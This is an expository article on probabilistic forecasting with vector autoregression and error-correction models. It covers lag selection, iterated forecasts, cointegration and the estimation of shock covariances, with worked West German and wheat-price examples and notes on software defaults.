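# Probabilistic forecasts from VAR and VECM models by simulating Gaussian shocks

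## What the method does and the two models it starts from

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a statistical model of several time series in which each series depends on its own recent values and those of all the others. Economists use VARs to forecast related quantities such as inflation, unemployment and interest rates. A vector error-correction model (VECM) is a VAR rewritten for series that don't return to a fixed level but stay close to one another. Once fitted, either model can forecast every series any number of steps ahead. A forecaster can also run the fitted model forward many times with random shocks added to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that inflation will exceed 4% a year from now, or that it will do so while unemployment is rising.

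Many users of forecasts need probabilities more than a single central forecast. In *Spatial Meteorological, Socio-Economic, and Political Risks in Probabilistic Electricity Demand Forecasting*, Zimmermann and Ziel (2024) forecast hourly electricity demand in 24 European countries up to a year ahead, for grid operators, power plants and energy traders. A weather system can bring cold to several countries at once, and an economic crisis can lower demand in all of them. Separate forecasts would misjudge the risk to a connected grid, so Zimmermann and Ziel simulate the countries jointly. Their model is more elaborate than a VAR, but it also produces a large collection of possible futures.

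For a VAR or a VECM the procedure has four steps.

1. Fit the model to the data up to the last observed date, the forecast origin T.
2. Estimate the covariance matrix of the shocks from the model's in-sample errors.
3. Draw a random normal shock for each future date, with that covariance, and feed the shocks through the model to get one possible future for all the series. Repeat this several thousand times.
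4. At each horizon h (the number of steps ahead), sort the simulated values of a series and read off the quantiles. The 5% and 95% quantiles bound a 90% interval.

### The vector autoregression

A VAR of order p, or VAR(p), for K series has the equation

y(t) = ν + A₁y(t−1) + … + Aₚy(t−p) + u(t)

Here y(t) is the vector of the K values at date t, ν is a vector of constants, and each Aᵢ is a K by K matrix of coefficients. The shock u(t) is the part of y(t) that cannot be predicted from past values. It has mean zero and a constant covariance matrix Σ, and shocks at different dates are independent. The entry in row j and column k of A₁ is how much the expected value of series j rises when series k was one unit higher in the previous period, other things equal.

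Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, fit a typical small VAR to quarterly US data from 1960 to 2000. It has three series (inflation, the unemployment rate and the federal funds interest rate) and four lags, so each equation has twelve lag coefficients and a constant. Applying ordinary least squares to each equation separately is enough to estimate them. A VAR with K series and p lags has K²p lag coefficients, which is 36 here but would be 400 for ten series with four lags.

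The right-hand side of each equation contains only past values. This quarter's inflation, for example, does not appear in the equation for this quarter's interest rate, although the two move together. Σ captures such same-period relationships as correlations between the shocks, so a simulation that drew each series' shock independently would lose them.

### Unit roots and cointegration

A series is stationary if its mean and variance do not change over time, and if the covariance between two of its values depends only on how far apart they are. The simplest example is a single series

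x(t) = ρx(t−1) + u(t), with ρ between −1 and 1.

If ρ is 0.8, a shock of one unit adds 0.8 to x after one step and about 0.1 after ten. The variance of x converges to σ²/(1 − ρ²), where σ² is the variance of the shock. For ρ = 0.8, that is about 2.8σ².

With ρ = 1 the series becomes a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a shock. The series is the sum of all its past shocks, and its variance after t steps is tσ², so after 100 steps its standard deviation is ten times that of a single shock. Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, explain that a shock has a temporary effect on a stationary series and a permanent effect on one like the random walk. The random walk has a unit root. Its changes, Δx(t) = x(t) − x(t−1), are the shocks, which are stationary. Econometricians call a series that becomes stationary after differencing once "integrated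 of order one", or I(1).

The name comes from an equation. For a VAR, one solves

det(I − A₁z − … − Aₚzᵖ) = 0

for z, where I is the identity matrix. If all solutions are larger than one in absolute value, the system is stationary. A solution at z = 1 is a unit root. In the case of one series with one lag the equation is 1 − ρz = 0, which gives z = 1.25 for ρ = 0.8 and z = 1 for the random walk.

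Two series can each have a unit root and yet never drift far apart. Take the price of wheat in a northern town, n(t), and in a southern town, s(t). Traders buy where wheat is cheap and sell where it is dear, which narrows any gap. The following equations have the form of an example by Johansen (2014), in *Times Series*, with numbers chosen here for illustration:

Δn(t) = −0.2 [n(t−1) − s(t−1)] + u₁(t)

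Δs(t) = 0.1 [n(t−1) − s(t−1)] + u₂(t)

When the northern price is higher, it tends to fall by a fifth of the gap, and the southern price tends to rise by a tenth of it. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap follows a stationary process with ρ = 0.7. In the combination n + 2s, the gap terms cancel, leaving Δ(n + 2s) = u₁ + 2u₂, which makes n + 2s a random walk. The two prices therefore share one random-walk trend and have one stable relation between them. If the north stands at 104 and the south at 101, the expected prices both approach 102. Later shocks shift the trend permanently, so nothing pulls the prices back to 102 afterward.

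Series with unit roots are cointegrated when some combination of them is stationary. Johansen illustrates this with two US interest rates, on six-month Treasury bills and three-year bonds, over 229 months from 1987 to 2006. Both rates wander, but the spread between them looks much more stable. Two series may not be cointegrated even if economic theory links them. In their tests, Engle and Granger found cointegration between consumption and income, and between short and long interest rates, but not between wages and prices.

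### The error-correction form

A VECM puts the stable relations into the equation explicitly. With one lagged change, and leaving out the constants, it reads

Δy(t) = αβ′y(t−1) + ΓΔy(t−1) + u(t)

The matrix β has K rows and r columns, and each column holds the weights of one stationary combination. The product β′y(t−1), where the prime means that rows and columns are swapped, is therefore a list of r numbers, the distances of the system from its long-run relations at the previous date. The matrix α, also K by r, holds the adjustment speeds, which are how much each series moves in response to each distance. The K by K matrix Γ holds the short-run effects of the last change in each series on the next change in every series. In the wheat example, β is (1, −1)′, α is (−0.2, 0.1)′ and Γ is zero.

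The cointegrating rank r is the number of independent stationary combinations of the series. The remaining K − r dimensions are common trends, which are random walks that the series share. The wheat prices have K = 2 and r = 1, so they share one trend. Zimmermann and Ziel compared three models of the slow economic and political movements in electricity demand, and the model with a single trend for all of Europe performed best for most countries. If 24 series shared one common trend, their rank would be 23.

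The VECM is not a rival to the VAR. As Lütkepohl, in *Vector Autoregressive Models*, shows, it comes from subtracting y(t−1) from both sides of a VAR and rearranging. For a VAR(2) the result is

Δy(t) = Πy(t−1) + ΓΔy(t−1) + u(t), with Π = A₁ + A₂ − I and Γ = −A₂.

The shocks are the same, and no information is lost. The wheat equations, for instance, are also a VAR(1) in which the expected northern price is 0.8n + 0.2s and the expected southern price is 0.1n + 0.9s. The VECM adds the restriction that Π has rank r, so Π can be written as αβ′. If r = 0, the level term vanishes and the model is a VAR in changes. If r = K, Π is unrestricted and the model is the ordinary VAR in levels.

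The separate estimates of α and β depend partly on a convention. Doubling β and halving α leaves their product unchanged, so the data cannot determine the two separately, and software usually sets one weight in each column of β to 1. This choice does not affect the forecasts, which depend only on the product.

The two models have separate origins. Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, argued that the large economic models of the day rested on assumptions, few of them credible, about which variables influence which. Sims proposed that the model should explain every variable in it, and fitted a six-variable VAR with four lags to quarterly data for the United States and West Germany, with 144 lag coefficients per country. In 1987, Engle and Granger developed the theory of cointegration, proved that cointegrated series always have an error-correction form, and provided a two-step estimation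 method. In the same year Johansen (1987), in *Statistical Analysis of Cointegration Vectors*, assumed normal shocks and derived maximum likelihood estimates of the stationary combinations and a test for how many there are. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, compare these models with recent neural-network forecasters and still regard the VAR as the natural starting point for small systems and for work in which long-run relations matter.

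### From a mean to a distribution

The forecaster cannot observe the shocks, because computing them would require the true coefficients. The forecaster instead uses the residuals, û(t), which are the differences between the observed values and the fitted model's values for the same dates. Their covariance matrix, Σ̂, serves as an estimate of Σ. This estimate is reasonable but not exact, partly because least squares chooses the coefficients that make the residuals as small as possible.

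In economics, "shock" often means a distinct cause, such as a surprise decision by the central bank. The shock u(t) in a VAR is only a forecast error, and an error in the interest-rate equation may mix a policy decision with news about oil prices or anything else. Economists disagree about the further assumptions needed to separate these causes, but forecasting requires none of them, as Sims pointed out in defending the approach. It is enough to know how large the errors tend to be and how they move together.

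A few more terms describe the output. A point forecast is one number for each series and horizon, for example inflation of 2.5% four quarters ahead. An interval forecast is a range with a stated probability, such as 1% to 4% with probability 90%. Both summarise the predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible future values, including combinations of values of different series at different dates. A path is one simulated future for all the series from the first step to the last. (The usage varies: for Wolf and Wunderli (2015), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, a "path forecast" is the sequence of point forecasts.)

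Simulated paths capture how forecast errors in different quarters are related, which separate intervals for each quarter do not. If each of eight quarterly intervals has a 90% chance of containing the outcome and the errors are independent from quarter to quarter, the chance that all eight contain it is only 43%. Errors at neighbouring horizons are usually similar, which raises that chance by an amount that depends on the model.

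Because the shocks have mean zero regardless of the past, the equation of a VAR determines the conditional mean, the average future value given the data so far, but none of these probabilities. Chen and Wang note that a full predictive distribution also requires a distribution for the shocks. The choice of distribution matters most in the tails. A normal shock lies more than three standard deviations from zero about once in 370 draws, compared with about once in 72 for a shock from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. The two assumptions therefore give very different probabilities of a crisis, even though the point forecast is the same.

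Normal shocks have a convenient property. In a VAR(1) without a constant, the next two values are

y(T+1) = A₁y(T) + u(T+1)

y(T+2) = A₁²y(T) + A₁u(T+1) + u(T+2)

At the forecast origin, y(T) is known. If the coefficients are also fixed, each future value in any VAR(p) or VECM is a known quantity plus a weighted sum of future shocks. Weighted sums of jointly normal shocks are jointly normal, so the whole future path (all K series at all h horizons) follows a single multivariate normal distribution. Any sum or difference of its parts is also normal. The spread generally grows with the horizon because more shocks enter the sum.

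Simple intervals therefore do not need simulation. The Python library statsmodels computes them with *VARProcess.forecast_interval*, which assumes that the series are Gaussian (normal). As the number of simulated paths grows, their quantiles converge to those of the exact normal distribution, so the formula is a good check on the simulation code. Simulation is useful for questions with no simple formula. For example, to estimate the probability that inflation exceeds 4% at some point in the next two years, the forecaster calculates the share of simulated paths in which it does. The same code also works with non-normal shocks or with coefficients that vary from path to path, and in both cases the exact normal result no longer holds.

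## Computing the point forecast step by step

The point forecast comes from the fitted equation with every future shock set to zero, its mean. The simulated paths use the same coefficients, so an error in the coefficients affects every path.

### Estimating the coefficients of a VAR

Each equation of a VAR is an ordinary regression of one series on a constant and the last p values of all K series. Number the dates so that the first p observations, which serve only as lags, come before date 1. Let Y be the K by T matrix of the remaining observations, and let Z be the matrix with a column for each date, containing a 1 and the p previous values of every series. Least squares then gives all the coefficients at once:

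(ν̂, Â₁, …, Âₚ) = YZ′(ZZ′)⁻¹

Lütkepohl (2005), in *New Introduction to Multiple Time Series Analysis*, shows that these are also the maximum likelihood estimates when the shocks are normal. A method that used the correlations between the shocks would give the same coefficients, because every equation has the same right-hand-side variables.

The estimates approach the true values in large samples but can be biased in small ones. Lütkepohl simulated 1,000 data sets of 30 observations from a VAR(2) with two series. Each series had a true coefficient of 0.5 on its own previous value, and the estimates averaged 0.41 and 0.44. Underestimating such coefficients tends to make forecasts return to the mean too quickly.

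Lütkepohl's main example is a VAR(2) for the quarterly growth of investment, disposable income and consumption in West Germany from 1960 to 1978. Growth is the change in the logarithm, so 0.02 means about 2%. There are 73 observations for the seven coefficients in each equation:

| Equation | Constant | Investment, lag 1 | Income, lag 1 | Consumption, lag 1 | Investment, lag 2 | Income, lag 2 | Consumption, lag 2 |
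|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | −0.017 | −0.320 | 0.146 | 0.961 | −0.161 | 0.115 | 0.934 |
| Income | 0.016 | 0.044 | −0.153 | 0.289 | 0.050 | 0.019 | −0.010 |
| Consumption | 0.013 | −0.002 | 0.225 | −0.264 | 0.034 | 0.355 | −0.022 |

Only three of the 18 lag coefficients are more than twice their standard error, so two lags may be too many.

### Choosing the number of lags

Adding lags always improves the fit to past data, but it also adds coefficients to estimate. Information criteria weigh one against the other. For a model with m lags, the common ones have the form

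ln det Σ̃(m) + c·mK²/T

Here Σ̃(m) is the covariance matrix of the residuals (calculated with divisor T), and mK² is the number of lag coefficients. The weight c is 2 in Akaike's criterion (AIC), 2 ln ln T in the Hannan–Quinn criterion (HQ) and ln T in Schwarz's criterion (SC, which many programs label BIC). The forecaster computes the criterion for each m up to some maximum and chooses the m with the lowest value.

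For the West German data, going from no lags to two lowers the first term by 0.68. The penalty for the 18 extra coefficients is 0.51 under AIC, 0.74 under HQ and 1.08 under SC. AIC is therefore lowest at two lags, while HQ and SC are lowest at zero. A model with no lags contains only constants, so its forecast for each growth rate is the past average at every horizon.

HQ and SC find the true number of lags as the sample grows, whereas AIC still has some chance of choosing too many. But the true number of lags doesn't always give the best forecasts. In two sets of simulations with 30 observations, Lütkepohl found that SC chose too few lags in more than 80% of the samples and still gave the smallest forecast errors of the methods compared. With 100 observations, the models chosen by the three criteria forecast about equally well. Real data may not come from a VAR with a small, fixed number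 of lags, in which case AIC may do better in moderate samples. Lütkepohl suggests comparing the criteria and perhaps repeating the analysis with different lag orders.

The comparison should use the same dates for every m. The *select_order* function in statsmodels ensures this by dropping early observations from the models with fewer lags.

### The recursion

With the coefficients estimated, the forecast for h steps ahead is

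ŷ(h) = ν̂ + Â₁ŷ(h−1) + … + Âₚŷ(h−p)

where ŷ(0) is the observed y(T), ŷ(−1) is y(T−1), and so on. In a VAR(2), step 1 uses two observed values, step 2 uses one forecast and one observed value, and later steps use only forecasts. This is the iterated forecast. If the model is right and the shocks are independent over time, the recursion with the true coefficients gives the conditional mean, which has the smallest mean squared error of any forecast based on the past of the series.

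For West German investment in the first quarter of 1979, the calculation is

−0.017 − 0.320(0.03637) + 0.146(0.00517) + 0.961(0.00599) − 0.161(0.02551) + 0.115(0.02434) + 0.934(0.01319)

= −0.0170 − 0.0116 + 0.0008 + 0.0058 − 0.0041 + 0.0028 + 0.0123 = −0.011

For the second quarter, the step 1 forecasts (−0.011, 0.020 and 0.022) take the place of the latest observations, which move back to the second lag:

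−0.017 − 0.320(−0.011) + 0.146(0.020) + 0.961(0.022) − 0.161(0.03637) + 0.115(0.00517) + 0.934(0.00599) = 0.011

| Series | Observed, 1978 Q3 | Observed, 1978 Q4 | Forecast, 1979 Q1 | Forecast, 1979 Q2 | Long-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.02551 | 0.03637 | −0.011 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Income | 0.02434 | 0.00517 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Consumption | 0.01319 | 0.00599 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.020 |

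The forecasts come from Lütkepohl. The rounded coefficients give 0.021 for income at step 2, presumably because the original calculation used more digits. The last column is the long-run mean, (I − Â₁ − Â₂)⁻¹ν̂, computed from the rounded coefficients, and the forecasts converge to it as the horizon grows. Weak consumption growth in the last two observed quarters accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the first investment forecast and investment's long-run mean. The predicted 1.1% fall in investment is small compared with its residual standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points.

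Adding the forecast changes to the last observed logarithm of a series gives its forecast level in logs. The two forecast changes in investment cancel, so the model predicts that investment in mid-1979 will be about the same as at the end of 1978.

### Estimating a VECM

In a VECM, the product αβ′ must have rank r, but ordinary least squares almost always gives a full-rank matrix. Johansen's method imposes the rank restriction using reduced-rank maximum likelihood. For a given r, it works as follows.

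1. Regress Δy(t) on the lagged changes and any constant outside the long-run relations, and keep the residuals R₀(t). Regress y(t−1) on the same variables and keep the residuals R₁(t). This removes the short-run movements from both.
2. Find the combination of the series in R₁ that has the strongest correlation with some combination of those in R₀. Then find the next strongest among combinations uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. A single eigenvalue calculation does all of this, and each eigenvalue is a squared correlation. The r combinations with the largest eigenvalues are the columns of β̂.
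3. Regress R₀ on β̂′R₁ to get α̂.
4. Subtract α̂β̂′y(t−1) from Δy(t) and regress the result on the lagged changes to get Γ̂.

Johansen's method works because a stable gap helps to predict the next changes, while a random walk does not. In the wheat example, the price gap n − s predicts how both prices will move, but n + 2s does not. The *vec* command in the statistics package Stata uses this method.

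If theory supplies β, least squares can estimate the remaining coefficients. Lütkepohl fitted a VECM to German long-term interest rates and quarterly inflation from 1972 to 1998. In theory the real interest rate is stationary, which gives inflation a weight of −4 in β because the interest rate is annual and the inflation rate quarterly. The maximum likelihood estimate was −3.96, with a standard error of 0.63, and fixing the weight at −4 hardly changed the other coefficients. In small samples, maximum likelihood occasionally gives weights far from the true ones, so it helps to compare the estimates with theory before forecasting.

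### Turning a VECM into a VAR in levels

A fitted VECM does not need a forecasting formula of its own. With one lagged change, undoing the rearrangement that turns a VAR into a VECM gives

y(t) = (I + αβ′ + Γ)y(t−1) − Γy(t−2) + u(t)

This VECM is a VAR(2) with A₁ = I + αβ′ + Γ and A₂ = −Γ, so the same recursion applies. With more lagged changes, A₁ = I + αβ′ + Γ₁, each middle matrix is Aᵢ = Γᵢ − Γᵢ₋₁, and the last is Aₚ = −Γₚ₋₁.

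The VAR in levels has one more lag than the VECM has lagged changes, and software packages differ in which number they use. The *lags* option of Stata's *vec* command sets the number of lags in levels, but the lag-selection results for a VECM in statsmodels give the number of lagged changes. Confusing the two gives a model with one lag too many or too few.

In the wheat example there are no lagged changes, and the forecasts start from a northern price of 104 and a southern price of 101. The northern price at step 1 is 0.8(104) + 0.2(101) = 103.4, and the southern price is 0.1(104) + 0.9(101) = 101.3. At step 2 they are about 103.0 and 101.5. The gap between the two prices shrinks from 3 to 2.1 at step 1 and 1.47 at step 2.

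### Checking for explosive forecasts

Each forecast is used to compute the next, so some coefficients make the forecasts grow without limit. The size of a single coefficient does not reliably show whether this will happen. For example, if each wheat price also responds to its own last change with a coefficient of 0.3, the conversion gives coefficients of 1.1 and 1.2 on the prices' own first lags, yet the forecasts do not explode.

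The usual check stacks the current and lagged values into one long vector, which turns a VAR(p) into a VAR(1). For p = 2 the stacked vector holds y(t) above y(t−1), and the coefficient matrix is

| | y(t−1) | y(t−2) |
|---|---|---|
| **y(t)** | A₁ | A₂ |
| **y(t−1)** | I | 0 |

This is the companion matrix. Its top row contains the VAR coefficients, and its bottom row copies y(t−1) down one place. Apart from the constants, forecasting h steps ahead means multiplying the starting vector by this matrix h times, which multiplies the component for an eigenvalue λ by λʰ. If every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, the effect of the starting point dies out. An eigenvalue of 1.02 more than doubles its component in 40 quarters.

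The eigenvalues are the reciprocals of the solutions z of the determinant equation that defines a unit root. For the West German model, the largest eigenvalue is 0.57 in absolute value, so the corresponding component shrinks to about a tenth of its size after a year. For a VECM with rank r, exactly K − r eigenvalues should equal 1, and the others should be smaller than 1 in absolute value. The wheat model with the added response to past changes has one eigenvalue of 1, one of 0.3 and a complex pair with absolute value 0.55.

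The statsmodels function *is_stable* classifies a model as stable if no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value. This includes a random walk, which has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, although Lütkepohl's definition of stability requires every eigenvalue to be below 1 in absolute value. Rounding can also put a computed unit eigenvalue slightly above or below 1, which may change the result for a converted VECM. Checking the eigenvalues, which the function prints with *verbose=True*, is safer than relying on its result.

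### Constants and trends

In a stationary VAR the constants determine the long-run mean, but in a model with unit roots they can make the forecasts rise or fall forever. For example, a random walk with constant ν has an expected value of y(0) + νt after t steps.

In a VECM the effect depends on where the constant appears. Suppose transport costs keep the northern wheat price 3 above the southern one on average. The constant then belongs inside the long-run relation, so both equations contain the term n(t−1) − s(t−1) − 3. Multiplying out gives a constant of 0.6 in the northern equation and −0.3 in the southern. These cancel in n + 2s, so the common trend has no drift.

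Now let the constants be 0.6 and 0.3. A constant inside the relation could not produce this pair, because the pair is not proportional to α. The combination n + 2s now rises by 1.2 at each step. In the long run the gap settles at 1 and both prices rise by 0.4 a step, or 40 over 100 steps. An unrestricted constant outside the relation gives the levels a drift, which the forecasts continue indefinitely.

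statsmodels offers both placements for a constant (*ci* inside and *co* outside) and for a linear trend (*li* and *lo*). As Lütkepohl points out, an unrestricted trend outside the relation can give the levels a quadratic trend, which is seldom plausible far ahead. When a model includes a trend or seasonal terms, the recursion must use their values for each future date.

### Iterated and direct forecasts

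The alternative to iterating is the direct method, which fits a separate regression for each horizon. To forecast four quarters ahead, it regresses each series on values of all the series from at least four quarters earlier, then applies the coefficients to the latest data. For a single series with one lag, the iterated forecast multiplies y(T) by ρ̂⁴, while the direct method estimates the four-quarter multiplier in a single regression. Clark and McCracken (2013), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, note that the two forecasts agree in large samples if the one-step model is correct.

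If the one-step model is wrong, iterating can compound its errors, and direct forecasts may be more accurate. Clark and McCracken cite earlier studies that reach this conclusion for VARs that are seriously enough misspecified. But they also report a comparison by Carriero, Clark and Marcellino in which iterated forecasts were slightly more accurate than direct ones, with a larger advantage for predictive distributions than for point forecasts.

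Direct regressions also don't produce joint paths by themselves. Each regression estimates the size of the errors at its own horizon, but not how they relate to the errors at other horizons. For a single series with ρ = 0.8, the one-step error is u(T+1) and the two-step error is 0.8u(T+1) + u(T+2). Their correlation is 0.62 because both contain u(T+1). Drawing errors separately from two direct regressions would make this correlation zero, which would distort probabilities such as that of inflation staying above 4% for two quarters running.

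For three series, the only covariance matrix the iterated method needs is Σ̂, which has six distinct entries, because the recursion carries each shock forward to every later date. Estimating the covariance matrix of the errors at all horizons directly would involve 300 distinct entries for eight quarters.

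## Estimating the shock covariance from the residuals

Simulating paths requires estimates of both the coefficients and the shock covariance Σ. Each date in the sample has a vector û(t) of K residuals. The product û(t)û(t)′ is a K by K matrix with the squared residuals on its diagonal and the products of pairs of residuals everywhere else. Averaging these matrices over all dates gives an estimate of Σ.

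### Checking for autocorrelation first

The simulation draws each date's shocks independently of earlier ones, so if the real shocks are linked over time, no single covariance matrix can make the simulated paths right. Such links can arise when the model has too few lags or omits a seasonal pattern.

If the shocks in a random walk have variance σ² and a correlation of 0.3 with the previous shock, 0.09 with the one before that, and so on, the sum of four successive shocks has variance 6.2σ². Four independent draws give only 4σ², so the simulated interval four steps ahead would be a fifth too narrow. With negative autocorrelation it would be too wide. Autocorrelation also makes the point forecast less accurate, because the forecast ignores the information in the last residual about the next shock. In a model with lagged values on the right-hand side, autocorrelated shocks generally bias the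 least squares coefficients even in large samples.

The usual check is a portmanteau test, which combines the autocorrelations at many lags into one number. Let Ĉᵢ be the matrix of covariances between the residuals at one date and those i dates earlier. The statistic for the first m lags is

Q = T Σᵢ tr(Ĉᵢ′Ĉ₀⁻¹ĈᵢĈ₀⁻¹), summed over i = 1, …, m

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a single series, Q is T times the sum of the squared autocorrelations. If the shocks of a VAR(p) are not autocorrelated, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K²(m − p) degrees of freedom. For three series, two lags and m = 10, that is 72 degrees of freedom, and a value of Q above about 93 would be evidence of autocorrelation at the 5% level.

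In statsmodels, *test_whiteness* computes Q, with m = 10 by default. An option corrects for small samples by giving more weight to the longer lags. The VECM version uses K²(m − p + 1) − Kr degrees of freedom, where p is the number of lags in levels. This is the same as for a VAR when r = K.

A high Q statistic is a reason to add lags or seasonal terms and refit the model, although an information criterion may favor fewer lags. A model with few lags may give good point forecasts but still leave autocorrelation in the residuals, which distorts the spread of the simulated paths. A forecaster who mainly wants probabilities therefore has some reason to accept an extra lag. A low Q is weaker evidence because the test can miss modest autocorrelation in a short sample. It also does not show that the shocks are independent, since their variance may still change over time.

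### Two divisors

There are two standard estimators of Σ, which differ only in the divisor:

Σ̃ = (1/T) Σₜ û(t)û(t)′

Σ̂ = (1/(T − Kp − 1)) Σₜ û(t)û(t)′

Σ̃ is the maximum likelihood estimator for normal shocks. Σ̂ adjusts for the Kp + 1 coefficients in each equation.

The adjustment is necessary because the residuals are on average smaller than the shocks they estimate. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared residuals in each equation. The true coefficients would give residuals equal to the shocks, so the minimised sum is at most the sum of squared shocks, and almost always less. If each equation has as many coefficients as observations, it fits the data perfectly and all the residuals are zero, however large the shocks were.

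Algebra gives the size of the effect. Let U be the K by T matrix of shocks, and Z the matrix of right-hand-side variables. The matrix of residuals is then

Û = UM, with M = I − Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹Z

Multiplying by M removes from the shocks whatever the Kp + 1 rows of Z can explain by chance. The diagonal entries of M add up to T − Kp − 1, so if Z were fixed in advance, the expected value of ÛÛ′ would be (T − Kp − 1)Σ and Σ̂ would be unbiased. In a VAR, Z contains past values of the series, which depend on past shocks, so dividing by T − Kp − 1 only approximately corrects the bias.

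As T grows with K and p fixed, the ratio of the two divisors approaches 1. Lütkepohl proves that both estimators converge to Σ and have the same large-sample distribution as the average of the products of the true, unobserved shocks. In small samples the two estimators can differ greatly. The last column of the following table gives the share of one-step outcomes that would fall inside a nominal 90% interval based on Σ̃, assuming that Σ̂ is correct and the coefficients are exact.

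| Series | Lags | Observations | Coefficients per equation | Variance, Σ̃ relative to Σ̂ | Standard deviation, Σ̃ relative to Σ̂ | Coverage of a 90% interval from Σ̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 300 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 90% |
| 3 | 2 | 73 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 88% |
| 3 | 8 | 52 | 25 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 76% |

The middle row has the dimensions of the West German model. The last row corresponds to 15 years of quarterly data, with the first eight quarters used as lags. In that row, the variances in the unadjusted matrix are roughly half what they should be, and about one outcome in four would fall outside a nominal 90% interval.

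Σ̂ is therefore the better choice for simulation. Σ̃ belongs in likelihoods and in the information criteria for choosing lags, whose penalties already account for the number of coefficients. Σ̂ corrects only the estimated size of the shocks. Neither matrix includes the forecast error that comes from using estimated coefficients.

### Which divisor the software uses

Software packages differ in how they estimate the shock covariance, and statsmodels uses different defaults for VAR and VECM. In R, the fable package's VECM code is in *R/vecm.R*. Stigler's *Multivariate linear models* provides code for both models in the tsDyn package.

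| Software | Model | Name of the matrix | Divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| statsmodels | VAR | *sigma_u* | T minus coefficients per equation |
| statsmodels | VAR | *sigma_u_mle* | T |
| statsmodels | VECM | *sigma_u* | T |
| fable | VECM | *sigma2* | T minus coefficients per equation |
| tsDyn | VAR and VECM | *sigma*, in the summary | T minus coefficients per equation |

For a VAR, both the interval formula and the simulation function in statsmodels use the adjusted matrix. If each equation has exactly as many coefficients as there are observations, the code returns "not a number" for every entry of this matrix. For a VECM, the statsmodels intervals use the unadjusted matrix, which has the same name as the adjusted matrix for a VAR. Someone who fits both models to the same data will therefore get somewhat narrower VECM intervals for a reason unrelated to cointegration.

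Multiplying the VECM covariance matrix by T/(T − d) corrects this, where T is the number of observations and d is the number of coefficients per equation. With three series, one long-run relation, one lagged change and a constant, d is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. For 73 observations, the correction raises the standard deviations by 3.6%.

This count leaves out the weights in β, as do the counts in fable and tsDyn. The product αβ′ has 2Kr − r² free parameters, but only the Kr adjustment speeds count towards d. In the example, this omits two parameters across three equations, which hardly matters. With many series and several long-run relations, it omits more, and the adjusted matrix may still be slightly too small.

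### Reading the West German matrix

For the VAR(2) of West German growth rates, Lütkepohl reports the following Σ̂. The entries are in squared percentage points.

| | Investment | Income | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investment** | 21.30 | 0.72 | 1.23 |
| **Income** | 0.72 | 1.37 | 0.61 |
| **Consumption** | 1.23 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard deviations of the shocks, which are 4.6 percentage points for investment, 1.2 for income and 0.9 for consumption. Investment is by far the hardest of the three to predict. Its point forecast for the first quarter of 1979 is −1.1%, with a 90% interval from −8.7% to 6.5%.

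Dividing a covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation. For income and consumption it is

0.61/√(1.37 × 0.89) = 0.55

Investment has a correlation of 0.28 with consumption and 0.13 with income. The matrix can also be used to update the forecast of one series once another is known. If income growth turns out one point above its forecast, we should expect consumption growth to be 0.61/1.37, or 0.45, points above its own forecast.

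### How precise the estimate is

If the shocks are normal, an estimated variance has a relative standard error of about √(2/T), or 17% for 73 observations. The relative error of an estimated standard deviation is about half that, or 8%. The estimated variance of the investment shock is 21.3, with a standard error of about 3.5 and a rough 95% confidence interval from 14 to 28. The half-width of the 90% forecast interval for investment could therefore be between 6.2 and 8.7 percentage points.

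The corresponding standard error for an estimated covariance between series j and k is √((σⱼⱼσₖₖ + σⱼₖ²)/T), where σⱼₖ is the entry of Σ in row j and column k. Using the estimates in place of the true values gives 0.15 for income and consumption, so their covariance of 0.61 is clearly positive. For investment and income, the standard error is 0.64 and the covariance is 0.72, so we can't tell from the data whether those two shocks are related.

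Variance estimates improve slowly as the sample grows. With Gaussian shocks, a relative standard error of 10% requires 200 observations, or 50 years of quarterly data, and the true variance may well have changed over that time. Heavy tails make the estimate less precise. For shocks from Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the relative standard error of a variance is √(8/T), twice its value for Gaussian shocks.

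In the West German model, the choice of divisor changes the variances by 10%, which is less than one standard error. The choice still matters because the unadjusted matrix is too small on average, whereas sampling error can go in either direction. Lütkepohl shows that in large samples with normal shocks, the errors in the covariance matrix are independent of the errors in the coefficients, so a sample that overstates the variances is no more likely to overstate the coefficients.

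### What the covariances do to joint forecasts

One step ahead, the interval for a single series depends only on its own variance. Setting all the covariances to zero would therefore leave the three intervals for West Germany in the first quarter of 1979 unchanged, but it would cause errors in any forecast that involves more than one series.

The variance of the sum of two shocks is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. For the income and consumption shocks this is 1.37 + 0.89 + 2(0.61) = 3.48, which gives a standard deviation of 1.87 points. Omitting the covariance would reduce the variance to 2.26 and the standard deviation to 1.50 points, making the interval for the sum 19% too narrow. The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances minus twice the covariance. Consumption growth minus income growth is the growth of the share of income that households spend, and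 its shock has a variance of 1.04. Omitting the covariance would make the interval for this difference 47% too wide.

Joint probabilities in the tails change even more. With a shock correlation of 0.55, the chance that income and consumption growth both fall below their own 5% quantiles in the same quarter is 1.4%, or about once in 18 years. With independent shocks it is 0.25%, or about once in 100 years.

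The effect of correlation on sums grows with the number of series. If 24 series have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of their total is 2.8 times what independent draws would give.

In a cointegrated system, the covariances also determine how uncertainty divides between the stable relation and the common trend. Suppose the shocks to the two wheat prices each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because the same harvest news reaches both towns. The shock to the price gap, u₁ − u₂, then has variance 0.4, and the shock to the common trend, u₁ + 2u₂, has variance 8.2. Setting the correlation to zero changes these variances to 2 and 5. The simulated gap's standard deviation would then be more than twice the correct value at every horizon, and the trend's would be 22% too small.

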